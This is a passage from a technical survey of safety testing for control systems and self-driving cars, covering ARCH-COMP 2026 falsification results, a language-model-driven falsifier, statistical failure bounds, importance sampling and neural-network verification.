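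The models included the automatic-transmission car, an engine's fuel controller, five cars following one another, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system and a pacemaker. A few contained learned components, such as a neural network that positions a levitating magnet and another that controls a steam condenser. None of the models included a camera, and VerifAI was not among the tools tested. The results therefore concern searches over a few control signals and may not apply to road scenes.

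The table gives results for four requirements in the fixed format. CC5 is a nested requirement on the gaps between the five cars, and NN requires the magnet to settle near its target position. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets. A dash means no result.

| Tool | How it chooses tests | AT1 | AT6b | CC5 | NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
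| Random sampling | Uniform draws | 0 | 10 (472) | 10 (37) | 10 (277) |
| ARIsTEO | Linear surrogate | 0 | 4 (982) | 10 (33) | 10 (129) |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with hand-written scores | 0 | 9 (294) | 10 (92) | 10 (53) |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 (31) | 10 (53) | 10 (5) | – |
| FalCAuN | Learns a finite-state model | – | – | – | – |
| FlexiFal | Decision-tree surrogate | – | 10 (265) | 10 (450) | – |
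| ForeSee | Tree search over parts of the formula | 8 (473) | 10 (252) | 10 (52) | 10 (127) |
| GLLMPro | Large language model | 10 (1) | 9 (317) | 7 (251) | 10 (158) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5 (1,132) | 6 (782) | 10 (32) | 10 (76) |

Random sampling succeeded in all ten trials on 15 of the 29 requirements in this format, so on roughly half of the benchmark a clever search can offer little advantage except speed. Several tools were also slower than random sampling on CC5. AT1 separates the methods better. FalCAuN entered only the other format, where it reportedly violated AT1 in every trial, probably because it tries only throttle values of 0, 50 and 100 and brake values of 0 and 325. Its search therefore includes the combination of extreme values that random draws miss.

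Among the 2026 tools, CRLFal has the best record on the problems it was entered for, which were only the transmission and the five cars. Its learning agent builds the input signal piece by piece, with a reward that reflects how much each piece contributed to a violation. Although its developers capped it at 100 simulations, it found a violation in every trial on 15 of the 16 requirements and in eight of ten trials on the other.

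The averages cover successful trials only, so they can make an unreliable tool look efficient. On CCx, which requires all five cars to keep their distance, ATheNA averaged just 47 simulations but failed in seven of ten trials.

The tools also started with different amounts of help. The teams had agreed to configure them "without introducing additional knowledge about the solutions", but ATheNA is designed to use an engineer's knowledge, and its team wrote a scoring function for each requirement after reverse-engineering the models. For AT51, the function steers the first three throttle values towards 35%, 0% and 50% and gives robustness no weight. Even so, ATheNA needed 86 simulations on average in the fixed format, while random sampling needed 21. FlexiFal's team chose the size of its initial data set by trial and error. Ψ-TaLiRo, whose figures date from 2025, had a harder task than the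 others because its 1,500 simulations had to cover all of a model's requirements together.

Khandait and colleagues name no winner for 2026, and FReaK, the strongest tool of 2025, was missing. In Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, FReaK succeeded in all ten trials on each of the 21 requirements it attempted in the free format. It found a violation of AT1 after about 5 simulations on average and of the steam condenser's pressure requirement after 45. No tool found a violation of the condenser requirement in 2026, so that year's table understates what existing methods can do.

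Results can also vary between years. ARIsTEO found violations of AT6c, a variant of AT6b, in all ten trials in 2025 and in none in 2026, although the reported settings were the same.

### Checking the submitted counterexamples

Because teams run the tools on their own computers, the organisers replay the submitted inputs. They check that the inputs lie within the permitted ranges and violate the requirement, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict. This validation began in 2021, when Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues found configuration errors and numerical discrepancies among the submissions (*ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*). Khandait, who led the validation in 2026, also belongs to the Ψ-TaLiRo team. The organisers found no sign of cheating.

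Some rejections come from the checking itself. In one fuel-control test, ARIsTEO's throttle values stayed just below the forbidden value of 61.2 degrees, but the results file rounded them up to 61.2 and the validator rejected them. FalCAuN's problem was more substantial. It evaluates requirements only at fixed points in time, so a run it counts as a violation may satisfy the requirement between those points. The validator does not yet support the F-16 or the five synthetic models, so their results remain unchecked.

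### A language model as the search algorithm

The numerical methods work with a list of numbers and a score. They do not use the fact that seven of the ten numbers in AT1 are throttle positions, or that more throttle makes a car faster. LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published in September 2026, gives this information to a large language model, which proposes the tests.

A program first extracts the names of the input signals from the Simulink files. The prompt contains these names with their ranges, the formula to violate, and up to ten of the most recent tests. The language model generates one new input, the simulator runs it, and the monitor scores the run. The result is added to the prompt for the next round. The first prompt contains no earlier tests, so the first input is based only on the names, the ranges and the formula.

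For each earlier test, the prompt gives the robustness, the output values at several times, and the critical time, which is the moment that determines the robustness. In the AT1 run that peaked at 119.6, the critical time is 20 seconds, when the speed was highest within the window. For nested formulas, the program finds the critical time by working inwards from the outermost operator. In one of the paper's examples, at every moment of the first 10 seconds, a signal must be at least zero at some point between 1 and 3 seconds later. The outer "always" has its lowest robustness at second 2, but the signal value responsible occurs at second 3, so the critical time is 3. Lowering the signal there reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54.

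Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 specifications using gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and compared its results with those from the 2025 competition in the free format. LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14, including two ties. On six, it found a counterexample in the first simulation of each of the ten runs. The table shows some of its best and worst results, in the same notation as before.

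| Specification | LLM-Falsifier | FReaK | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, car's speed | 10 (1) | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| AT6b, speed at low engine speed | 10 (4.7) | 10 (6.2) | 10 (251) |
| CCx, gaps between five cars | 10 (9) | 10 (111) | 7 (338) |
| CC4, gap between the last two cars | 5 (59) | 10 (177) | 0 |
| NN, magnet's position | 1 (97) | 10 (2) | 10 (39) |
| AT51, staying in first gear | 0 | 10 (8.7) | 1 (923) |
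| SC, steam condenser's pressure | 0 | 10 (45) | 0 |

LLM-Falsifier also failed in every run on AT54, another gear requirement, and on a variant of NN with a wider tolerance. To save money, the researchers limited it to 100 simulations per run, against 1,500 for the other tools. They note that this may understate its success rate, and on CC4 it probably does. The lower limit does not explain the other failures well, because FReaK needed fewer than 50 simulations on average for each of them, and random sampling needed only 39 on NN. The researchers point instead to flat robustness scores on the gear requirements and to signal names that carry little information about cause and effect.

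Their ablation study, which used the still smaller gpt-5-nano, tests how much that information matters. With only numbered inputs and scores, the model needed 25 simulations on average to violate AT1 and failed in one run of ten. With the names and the formula, it needed 1.4 and never failed. On AT6b, the output values helped most, cutting the average from 51 simulations to 14. But on CC5, the model succeeded in all ten runs with only numbered inputs and scores and in seven with the full prompt, so the extra information can also mislead it.

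One of the six immediate successes, on another magnet requirement called NNx, can't depend on meaning, because gpt-5-nano found a counterexample at the first attempt in every run even without names or a formula. Random sampling in the competition's free format never found one. Perhaps the model tends to propose round or extreme values and the failures happen to lie there.

The benchmarks may also have been in the models' training data. The transmission requirements come from a 2015 benchmark paper, and reports on the competition have been online since 2017. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not discuss this. Their ablation doesn't settle the question, because removing the names would hinder recall as well as reasoning. AT1 hardly requires recall. In the reasoning text of an open-weight model they also tested, the only argument was that exceeding the limit needs high throttle and low brake.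 A newly written benchmark would be a better test for the harder cases.

GLLMPro, the language-model tool in the 2026 competition, provides a partly independent check, and its results are similarly uneven. It used the larger GPT-5 with the full 1,500 simulations. It found violations of AT1 and AT2 in the first simulation every time. It violated a pacemaker requirement after about 5 simulations on average, while random sampling needed 576 and succeeded in only six trials. On AT54 it was slower than random sampling, with 161 simulations against 48, and on CC5 it was slower and less reliable.

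Counting simulations leaves out the time spent choosing them. Each round of LLM-Falsifier with gpt-5-mini took 82 seconds on average for the transmission model, so the method makes most sense when simulations are slow. Larger language models did better on the hardest specifications, and newer ones may narrow the remaining gaps. The researchers also suggest using a language model to find promising regions and a numerical optimiser to refine the values, which could help where the names give little guidance.

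### When the search finds nothing

The steam condenser shows why an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. In 2026, several different methods failed to find a violation, each with up to 15,000 simulations in the free format, even though FReaK had found one in every trial the year before. No tool found a violation of the synthetic requirement SB2 in either year. It may have no counterexample, or the tools may all have missed it.

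Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system grows with additional sampling when no failure appears. This is true of random tests, which support a bound on the failure probability, but it doesn't always hold for a guided search, which may have run most of its tests in one region of the input space. *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues, 2017) says that a guided search that finds no failure permits no conclusion about correctness, and proposes reporting how much of the input space the search has covered.

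Their measure, cell occupancy, divides the input space into a grid of equal cells:

cell occupancy = log(number of cells with at least one test) / log(number of all cells)

The logarithms keep the figure readable when there are many cells, but they also make low coverage look better than it is. If each of the ten inputs in AT1 has ten intervals, the grid has 10 billion cells. A search with 1,500 tests can reach at most one cell in 6.7 million, yet its occupancy can be as high as 0.32. With three features, as in the pedestrian study, the same division gives 1,000 cells, and 1,294 random tests would fill about 73% of them on average, for an occupancy of 0.95. Engineers should therefore also ask for the percentage of cells filled.

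Adimoolam and colleagues prove that coverage can guarantee finding a counterexample if the simulator's output and the requirement vary continuously with the input, and at least one counterexample has a surrounding region in which every input also fails. If the cells are small enough, one of them lies entirely inside that region, and a search that keeps entering new cells must eventually test it. However, nobody knows in advance how small the cells must be, and the search could take billions of simulations. Gear changes and other sudden switches can also break the continuity condition.

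In practice, coverage is more useful for moving a search out of a local minimum. The algorithm by Adimoolam and colleagues divides the input space into regions by the robustness of the tests so far, samples more in regions that look low in robustness or underexplored, and starts local searches from the points with the lowest robustness. On a difficult requirement for an engine controller, it found a counterexample with every random seed they tried, while random sampling and the local optimiser alone found none. For neural-network controllers, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a similar method with two loops. The outer loop favours inputs that increase coverage, and the inner loop changes them slightly to reduce robustness.

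Researchers disagree about what tests should cover. A common alternative to covering inputs is to measure how evenly the system's states, such as its positions and speeds, fill the space of possible states. Star discrepancy measures this evenness, and dispersion gives the size of the largest gap. *Coverage Explorer* (2023) favours this approach and says that coverage-guided testing explores the entire state space, but no finite set of tests can do that when states vary continuously. Adimoolam and colleagues object that industrial simulators often don't expose their states and that a search can waste time on states the system can't reach. Covering inputs avoids both problems, but many well-spread inputs may all produce nearly the same behaviour.

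Coverage can also guide a search when there is no requirement to test against. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators* (2025) describes such a search, which also uses the discrete modes that a simulator reports, such as which gear is engaged. An engineer then has to judge whether the behaviours the search finds are acceptable, but it can reveal failures that nobody had thought to forbid.

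## Failure probabilities estimated from simulation

Engineers can estimate how often a system fails from random runs, but not from a guided search. In statistical model checking, an engineer fixes a distribution over scenarios, such as one defined by a Scenic program, draws independent runs from it, counts the failures and computes a bound on the failure probability. The calculation uses only the number of runs and failures, so the size of the system's neural networks doesn't affect it.

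### An exact bound from a count

Any such bound can be wrong, since a sample may by chance contain too few failures. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns et al., 2024) defines a method as sound if its intervals contain the true probability at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever that probability is. At 95% confidence, an interval may miss the true probability at most one time in twenty.

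The Clopper-Pearson bound meets this condition. Suppose that *k* of *n* independent runs fail. The upper bound at confidence *C* is the failure probability *u* for which

probability of *k* or fewer failures in *n* runs = 1 − *C*

If the true failure probability were above the upper bound *u*, the chance of seeing so few failures would be less than 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence level. For 3 failures in 1,000 runs, the observed failure rate is 0.3% and the 95% upper bound is about 0.77%, which is equivalent to a 95% lower bound of about 99.23% on the probability of success.

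Many engineers learn a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. When no run fails, the standard error is zero, so the formula puts the failure probability at exactly zero, however many simulations were run. Budde and colleagues found that many statistical model checkers use unsound methods, often because they rely on approximations of this kind.

With no failures, the Clopper-Pearson condition reduces to (1 − *u*)^*n* = 1 − *C*. Solving for *n* gives the number of clean runs needed:

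*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *u*)

To show with 99.9% confidence that a failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs ln(0.001) / ln(0.9999), or about 69,075, simulation runs without a failure. At 95% confidence, 29,956 are enough. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes about 2.3 times as many runs, whereas making the target ten times stricter takes about ten times as many.

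A single failure raises the requirement to about 92,300 runs. If an engineer plans 69,075 runs, sees one failure and then adds the missing 23,000, the guarantee no longer holds. A system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. Budde and colleagues warn against a more extreme version, in which a tool recomputes the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a tool that builds Clopper-Pearson bounds into larger safety arguments, avoids the problem by fixing the number of tests in advance.

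### The same arithmetic on the road

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to miles instead of runs in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Driving that far would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour.

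That is the least demanding case for fatalities. If the fleet's true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, showing the difference with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the fleet matches the crash rate reported at the time.

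The calculation also assumes that the vehicle and the roads stay the same, but no developer leaves its software unchanged for 12 years. The idea was not new either, and Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, that the published article mentions neither of its two predecessors in aerospace, which appeared almost 25 years earlier.

Simulation avoids most uneventful miles by starting each run shortly before something may go wrong. This gives a failure probability per encounter, so comparing it with road statistics requires knowing how often the encounter occurs. If a car meets a hesitating pedestrian once every 100 miles, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 means one failure per million miles from that scenario alone. Human drivers had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles from all causes.

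### Importance sampling

Random sampling takes many simulation runs when failures are rare. *Safe Start* (2026) gives the relative error of a single run as √((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the failure probability, and averaging *n* runs divides it by √*n*. For a failure probability of one in a million, reaching a relative error of 10% takes 100 million runs.

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the tests and then corrects for this. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in normal traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the tests. Each failing run then counts as *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) failures:

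estimated failure probability = (1/*n*) × sum of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the failing runs

Suppose one driver in 1,000 brakes hard after cutting in, and the tested car crashes in one in ten of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash probability is 1 in 10,000. If the engineer makes half of the simulated drivers brake hard, each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A thousand runs will produce about 50 crashes, which gives the correct estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001. With plain sampling, a thousand runs would contain about one hard-braking driver and probably no crash.

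The method is unreliable when the tests make some failures rarer than they are in traffic. If a type of crash is 100 times less likely in the tests, it will probably never occur there, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of a problem. If it occurs once in 1,000 runs, its weight of 100 adds 0.1 to the estimate, which is a thousand times the correct value in the example. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this under-coverage and warns that the estimator can collapse.

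One remedy is to draw some of the tests from a broad distribution, as in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026). For example, if a tenth of the tests come from the normal traffic distribution, no weight can exceed 10. Clopper-Pearson bounds do not apply to weighted runs, because they need a plain count of failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore proposes an estimator with its own guarantee for a finite number of weighted runs.

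### A crash rate for Autoware

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from single scenarios to continuous traffic. At each time step, the program multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make by the probability that it leads to a crash, and adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total is made to drive more dangerously than normal, while the others keep their natural behaviour. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios *P*/*q* over all its time steps.

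In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a University of Michigan test track. About 3,500 runs of at most one lap each took 936 hours and gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about 3.00 crashes per *million* miles.

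Liu and colleagues report that the method is "orders of magnitude" faster than plain simulation, but Autoware crashes so often that the speed-up was hardly needed. At the estimated rate of about one crash every 330 miles, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in some 33,000 miles, enough for a relative error of about 10%. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take 33 million miles, so a test on such a car would be much better evidence for the method.

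The check on accuracy is also weaker than it looks. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, only 2% less than in the records, but the researchers had adjusted how often the simulated drivers make mistakes until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics, so close agreement was to be expected. The check doesn't measure the error in Autoware's estimated crash rate. The program decides which manoeuvres are dangerous using a model of human driving, not the tested car, so it may undersample failures peculiar to Autoware. The researchers gave Autoware the true positions of other road users and assumed daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather. The estimate therefore leaves out all perception failures, which are a large part of why people worry about learned components.

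A separate part of the study tests individual skills at a "95% confidence level", but the term has a different meaning there. Autoware passed all 36 cases in which another car cut in, each repeated three times. Thirty-six random runs without a failure would show only that the failure probability is at most about 8%, with 95% confidence. The study's stronger result assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones.

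### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. A reinforcement-learning agent disturbs the simulation at every time step, for example by shifting the position at which the tested vehicle perceives another car. The agent's reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so it receives a lower reward for a less probable disturbance. If the run ends without a collision, the agent also receives a large penalty, which grows with the closest distance between the vehicles. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so with a large enough penalty, the most probable sequence that causes a collision has the highest total reward.

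*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied this to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in a highway cut-in. The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with random noise, so its failure probability under that noise distribution is below 0.15% at 95% confidence. After 1,000 training runs, the agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, more than 600 times that upper bound. The 94.6% does not estimate the failure probability, because the search was guided toward collisions.

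The agent also fell short of the goal, since most of its collisions followed one pattern and needed very improbable noise. A competing method, DiFS, repeatedly trains a diffusion model on the most dangerous noise sequences found so far. DiFS caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but they were more varied and needed far more probable noise. In four of its nine collisions, the truck's brakes physically could not prevent the impact. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

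### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a number measured in past runs, such as robustness or the largest error in estimated distance, to bound the same number for the next run. Suppose an engineer sorts the largest distance errors from 99 calibration runs. The next run's error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ordering, so with probability at least 95% it will not exceed the 95th smallest. If that value is 1.8 metres, the controller can keep a margin of that size. In general, for *n* runs and a permitted error rate α, the bound is the value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list.

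This guarantee holds for any finite number of runs large enough for that position to exist, and it requires no knowledge of the network or how the errors are distributed. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 calibration runs, far fewer than the 69,075 above. But the guarantee is weaker because the 1 in 10,000 is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, and with an unlucky set, errors will exceed the limit more often.

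The runs must also be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Successive images from one drive generally don't, because an error in one image tends to persist in the next. The engineer should therefore count whole runs rather than individual images. Calibrating in summer and driving in winter also breaks the assumption, as does retraining the network after calibration.

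### Guarantees in the 2026 competition

In the falsification competition, only Ψ-TaLiRo's Part-X algorithm came with probabilistic guarantees. It gives 95% confidence bounds on the share of the input space that violates a requirement. With inputs in the fixed format, the bounds are 11.6% to 27.7% for AT2 (the engine speed limit) and 0% to 0.056% for AT1 (the car's speed limit).

Some of the bounds can't be right. AT52 requires a car that shifts into second gear to stay there for 2.5 seconds. Part-X found a counterexample in all ten trials, yet its upper bound on the failure probability is zero. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find a counterexample, which suggests that more than 1% of the inputs fail. The flat robustness of gear requirements may explain the error.

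CC4 is a requirement on the gap between the last two of five cars. Part-X found no violation of it and again gave an upper bound of zero, but CRLFal found violations in eight of ten trials. Khandait and colleagues point out that guarantees matter most when a tool finds no failure. They publish the bounds but do not analyse them in depth.

Even a correct bound on the share of failing inputs is a bound on the failure probability only if all inputs are equally likely.

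### Doubling the share of rain

Every estimate in this section depends on a distribution that somebody chose. Suppose that a car fails in 2 of every 100,000 dry runs and in 80 of every 100,000 rainy ones:

| Share of rainy runs | Failures in dry runs | Failures in rainy runs | Total per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 16.0 | 17.6 |

The car meets a target of 1 in 10,000 with 10% rain but misses it by a wide margin with 20%, although nothing about the car has changed. Running more simulations at 10% would only make the figure of 9.8 more precise.

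Estimated crash rates can also depend heavily on how a simulation models variation in drivers' acceleration. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares models of this variation. A normal distribution, which makes extreme behaviour very rare, produced far too few simulated crashes. A distribution that allows more extremes produced a crash rate with no statistically significant difference from the real one.

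Engineers can correct the simulated distribution with field data. If 10% of simulated runs are rainy but weather records show 20% rain, they can count each rainy run twice and each dry run as 8/9 of a run, without rerunning the simulation. Liu and colleagues correct driver behaviour in a similar way, starting from crash studies that attribute about 41% of crashes to recognition errors and 33% to decision errors. They scale the probability of each error by a factor between 0.5 and 2, rerun the simulation, and repeat until the mix of crashes fits the records. These corrections work only for recorded conditions, and crash records from ordinary traffic contain little about how people behave around driverless cars.

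Another response is to prove a bound that holds for a whole family of distributions. If no scenario is more than *r* times as likely in reality as in the simulation, the real failure probability is at most *r* times the simulated one. Raising the share of rainy scenarios from 10% to 20% makes *r* equal to 2, so 69,075 runs without a failure at 10% rain still show a failure probability below 1 in 5,000 at 20% rain.

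Testing each condition separately gives a stronger result. With 69,075 runs without a failure in dry weather and as many in rain, the failure probability bound of 1 in 10,000 holds for any share of rain, at 99.8% confidence. Vin and colleagues similarly use a weighted sum to combine results for two conditions. However, ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations and would require about 71 million runs.

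Engineers can also choose a pessimistic distribution. Warner and colleagues assume position noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance along the road, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet that limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument is reasonable for the size of the errors but may not hold for their timing. Their model generates noise independently at each time step, whereas a real sensor may report a car half a metre too far away for several seconds, which could be more dangerous than larger errors that cancel out.

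None of these replies covers a condition that the scenario program never generates, such as snow, because *r* is then infinite.

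## Proofs about neural networks and the loops they control

A proof about a neural network covers infinitely many inputs, whereas a simulation tests one at a time. The engineer chooses a range for each input variable, which together define a box, and writes a condition on the output. A verifier then tries either to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the box or to find an input for which it does not.

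The usual test problem is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft and computes a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. A requirement might forbid the advisory "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

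For image classifiers, the box usually surrounds a single picture and lets each pixel change slightly. The proof then applies to that picture and its near copies. One common benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a robot's classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and replace a negative result with zero. Here is a small example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

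*a* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
*b* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
*y* = *a* + *b*

Suppose *y* must never exceed 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the requirement holds, but a verifier has to prove this without trying every input.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, works out a range of possible values for each layer in turn. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 2, and *y* lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is too loose to prove that *y* never exceeds 2.5. It is loose because the method treats *a* and *b* as independent, although they depend on the same inputs. In fact, *a* reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is 1, and *b* only when *x*₂ is −1.

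Linear bounds keep track of that dependence. For any *z* between −2 and 2, ReLU(*z*) is at most *z*/2 + 1, the straight line joining its two end points. Applying this line to both neurons gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The *x*₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. That is still too high, because the line lies above the ReLU everywhere except at its ends.

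A ReLU is exactly linear on each side of zero, so the verifier can remove the remaining error by splitting the box into cases:

1. If *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 0, then *a* = 0 and *y* = *b*, which is at most 2.
2. If *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 0, then *a* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, but the linear bound on *b* still allows *y* to reach 3. The verifier splits this case again:
   - If *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≤ 0, then *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at most 2.
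   - If *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ 0, then *y* = 2*x*₁, which is at most 2.

The cases cover the whole box, so *y* never exceeds 2 and the requirement holds. This procedure is called branch and bound. It saves work by splitting only where the bound is too loose, so the first case needed no second split. The leading verifiers process thousands of cases in parallel on graphics processors and adjust the slopes of their lines to tighten the bounds.

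### Why some networks are out of reach

Only neurons whose input can be either positive or negative within the box need splitting. Each one can double the number of cases, so 50 could produce about a million billion cases.

Better engineering can't remove this problem entirely, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Let inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false. For the clause "*p* or *q* or not *r*", the neuron ReLU(*r* − *p* − *q*) gives 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network with one such neuron per clause can count the false clauses, and some extra neurons can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the count never reaches zero then means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind and every other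 problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are manageable. The yearly competition for network verifiers includes 100 puzzles encoded in this way, with up to 100 variables each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all of them.

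### What verifiers can prove about networks alone

Thirteen tools took part in that competition, running on rented computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

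The totals hide large differences between problems. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Benchmark | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, large image classifier | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLO, simplified object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable, hard cases | 27 | 11 | 22 |
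| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |

When researchers first tried to verify ACAS Xu, some problems took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has 138 million, a size that Corso and colleagues considered generally out of reach in 2021, but some of its problems let only one pixel change, so a verifier doesn't have to split most neurons into separate cases.

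Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but many correct answers still lack a proof. One network in the competition classified 84% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the answer stable for 66% when each pixel could change by 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

The traffic-sign result is the most discouraging for driving. No tool proved any of the 45 requirements, and most were false.

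### From one decision to a closed loop

A proof about the controller alone can't show that a car keeps its distance, because that also depends on how the car moves. Closed-loop reachability analysis covers both by alternating between two steps:

1. Take a set that contains every state the system could be in, and compute a set that contains every command the network could give.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the plant could reach under those commands before the next decision. Then repeat.

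If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole period. But each set is slightly too large and is used to compute the next, so the excess can grow.

Suppose *x* is a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves the car by *u* = −*x*/2. The offset halves at each step, so a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within a millimetre of it after ten steps. Interval arithmetic gives a much looser bound because it adds the ranges of *x* and *u* as if the two were independent, although *u* always opposes *x*. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, then *u* lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the computed range for the new offset *x* + *u* is −1.5 to 1.5. The range grows by half at every step and reaches almost 58 metres on either side after ten.

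Zonotopes avoid this by writing every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If *x* = *e*, then *u* = −0.5*e* and the new offset is 0.5*e*, which is exact. A real network isn't linear, so the tool adds a new unknown at each step for the approximation error. If that error is at most 0.1 metres, the bound on the offset falls from 1 to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, and approaches 0.2. The errors stay small because this loop halves the earlier ones at each step, but they can accumulate in a loop that reacts more weakly.

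Many tools use Taylor models for the plant. A Taylor model describes the motion as a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. It covers every moment from one decision to the next. The interval tends to widen when the set of starting states is large, so tools often split that set into smaller boxes and analyse each separately.

### Four tools and twelve loops

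The best comparison of these methods comes from another category of ARCH-COMP, the competition whose falsification results appeared earlier. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 control systems. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved variety of zonotope. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The fourth tool, immrax, uses linear bounds with intervals or polytopes.

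The cruise-control problem shows what such a proof covers. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and sets the car's acceleration every tenth of a second. The car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, roughly 80 to 100 metres behind another vehicle, which suddenly brakes. For the next 5 seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. All four tools proved this, three of them in about 3 seconds or less and immrax in 0.12 seconds. The proof covers every starting state in those ranges, but only for one braking manoeuvre and a narrow band of starting speeds.

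A dash in the table means that a tool reported no result.

| System | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s | violated, 0.03 s |
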